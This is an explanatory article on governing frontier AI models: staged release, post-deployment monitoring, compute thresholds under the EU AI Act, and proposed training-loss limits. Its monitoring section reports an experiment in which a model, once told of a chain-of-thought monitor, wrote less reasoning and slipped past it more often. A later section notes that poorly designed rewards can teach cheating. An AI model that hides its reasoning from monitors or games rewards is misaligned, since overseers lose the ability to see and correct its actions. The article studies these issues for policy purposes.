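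OpenAI warns that the safeguards may also slow or stop work unrelated to security by mistake, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused task, but for developers who use Astra through their own software, the task ends.

OpenAI's decision in August still looks justified, because by the time it made the designation official, its experts had watched Astra break into a current browser. This one case doesn't prove that acting on weak evidence is always wise, since the next preliminary warning may be a false alarm.

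### Staged access and monitoring

Giving a model to a small group first limits the damage from anything the tests missed and gives defenders a head start. OpenAI began with organisations in its Daybreak programme, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days". A few days is enough to catch an obvious fault, but not to discover what a new model can do. GPT-3's users took weeks or months to show the public that it could program. The limits on Astra's advanced cyber functions were more useful because they remained in place after the wider release.

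Approved security companies will also mostly use the model for security work, so they are unlikely to discover an unexpected ability in chemistry. Wider access leads to more varied uses but exposes more people to the risk.

Monitoring after release covers what people actually do with a model. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to Astra's external users, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says came at a "significant compute cost". The system checks an agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. Because the agent keeps working during these checks, harm can occur before the system intervenes.

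Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and had a monitor read only the model's written reasoning. The monitor caught every attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the model wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks involved no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

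AISI also estimated that Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems when it solved them without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. If models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors will have to rely more on the models' actions.

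None of this works for a model that people can download and run themselves, because its developer can't monitor its use, withdraw it, or add safeguards to existing copies.

### Computation as a legal stand-in

Lawmakers who can't list every dangerous ability can regulate models by training computation, which is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold.

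This rule is useful because developers can apply it before training starts. They only have to estimate the computation, and don't need a good test or even a guess about what the model will be able to do. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so the rule directs attention to the developers most likely to build them.

But computation is a rough guide to ability. PaLM used roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the limit, and still surprised researchers with how well it solved problems step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting was worth more than a ninefold increase in training computation on many tests. By that measure, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with

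9 × 2 × 10²⁴ = 1.8 × 10²⁵

operations without prompting of this kind. It would have the ability of a model above the limit while remaining well below it.

Developers have also learned to do more with the same computation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each used less than 10²⁶ operations, many far less, as 凤凰网 reports. The statement covers models that advanced the frontier of ability, but doesn't give the number below Europe's limit of 10²⁵. A law with a limit of 10²⁶ would have missed most of that year's Claude models, while a low limit will cover more and more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper. A computation limit works best for deciding which models need testing and is a poor measure of danger.

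### A limit based on training loss

In his November essay, Pachocki proposed using loss instead. He published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models strong in cybersecurity and mathematics. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

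Loss has an advantage over computation because it also reflects better data and training methods, and it would have given a clear signal in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A developer with a model at 0.76, where the mathematical results began to appear, would need 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

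Pachocki proposes treating a large fall in loss as a reason to slow down and examine the model, whatever abilities it turns out to have. He doesn't claim that loss would reveal which abilities to expect, and he writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that the recent ones would appear at these levels.

The main weakness is that loss measures only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

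| OpenAI model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that developers under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

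In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that different companies' losses are also hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that even the sharp fall in OpenAI's own figures may be an artefact of the measurement. Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses and never proposed using loss alone.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research, place outside auditors in the companies, and make developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor. Unlike testing at public release, the wait gives researchers time to find an ability before it affects the next model.

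Anthropic has adopted a short version of the last measure. It promises not to use a new frontier model for research into more capable models for 14 days, and it has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company knows the original schedule or can see when the training starts. The same objection applies to OpenAI's pauses in August. Outside auditors with access to the training records could check such claims, and they could also see internal test results before a company decides which ones to publish.
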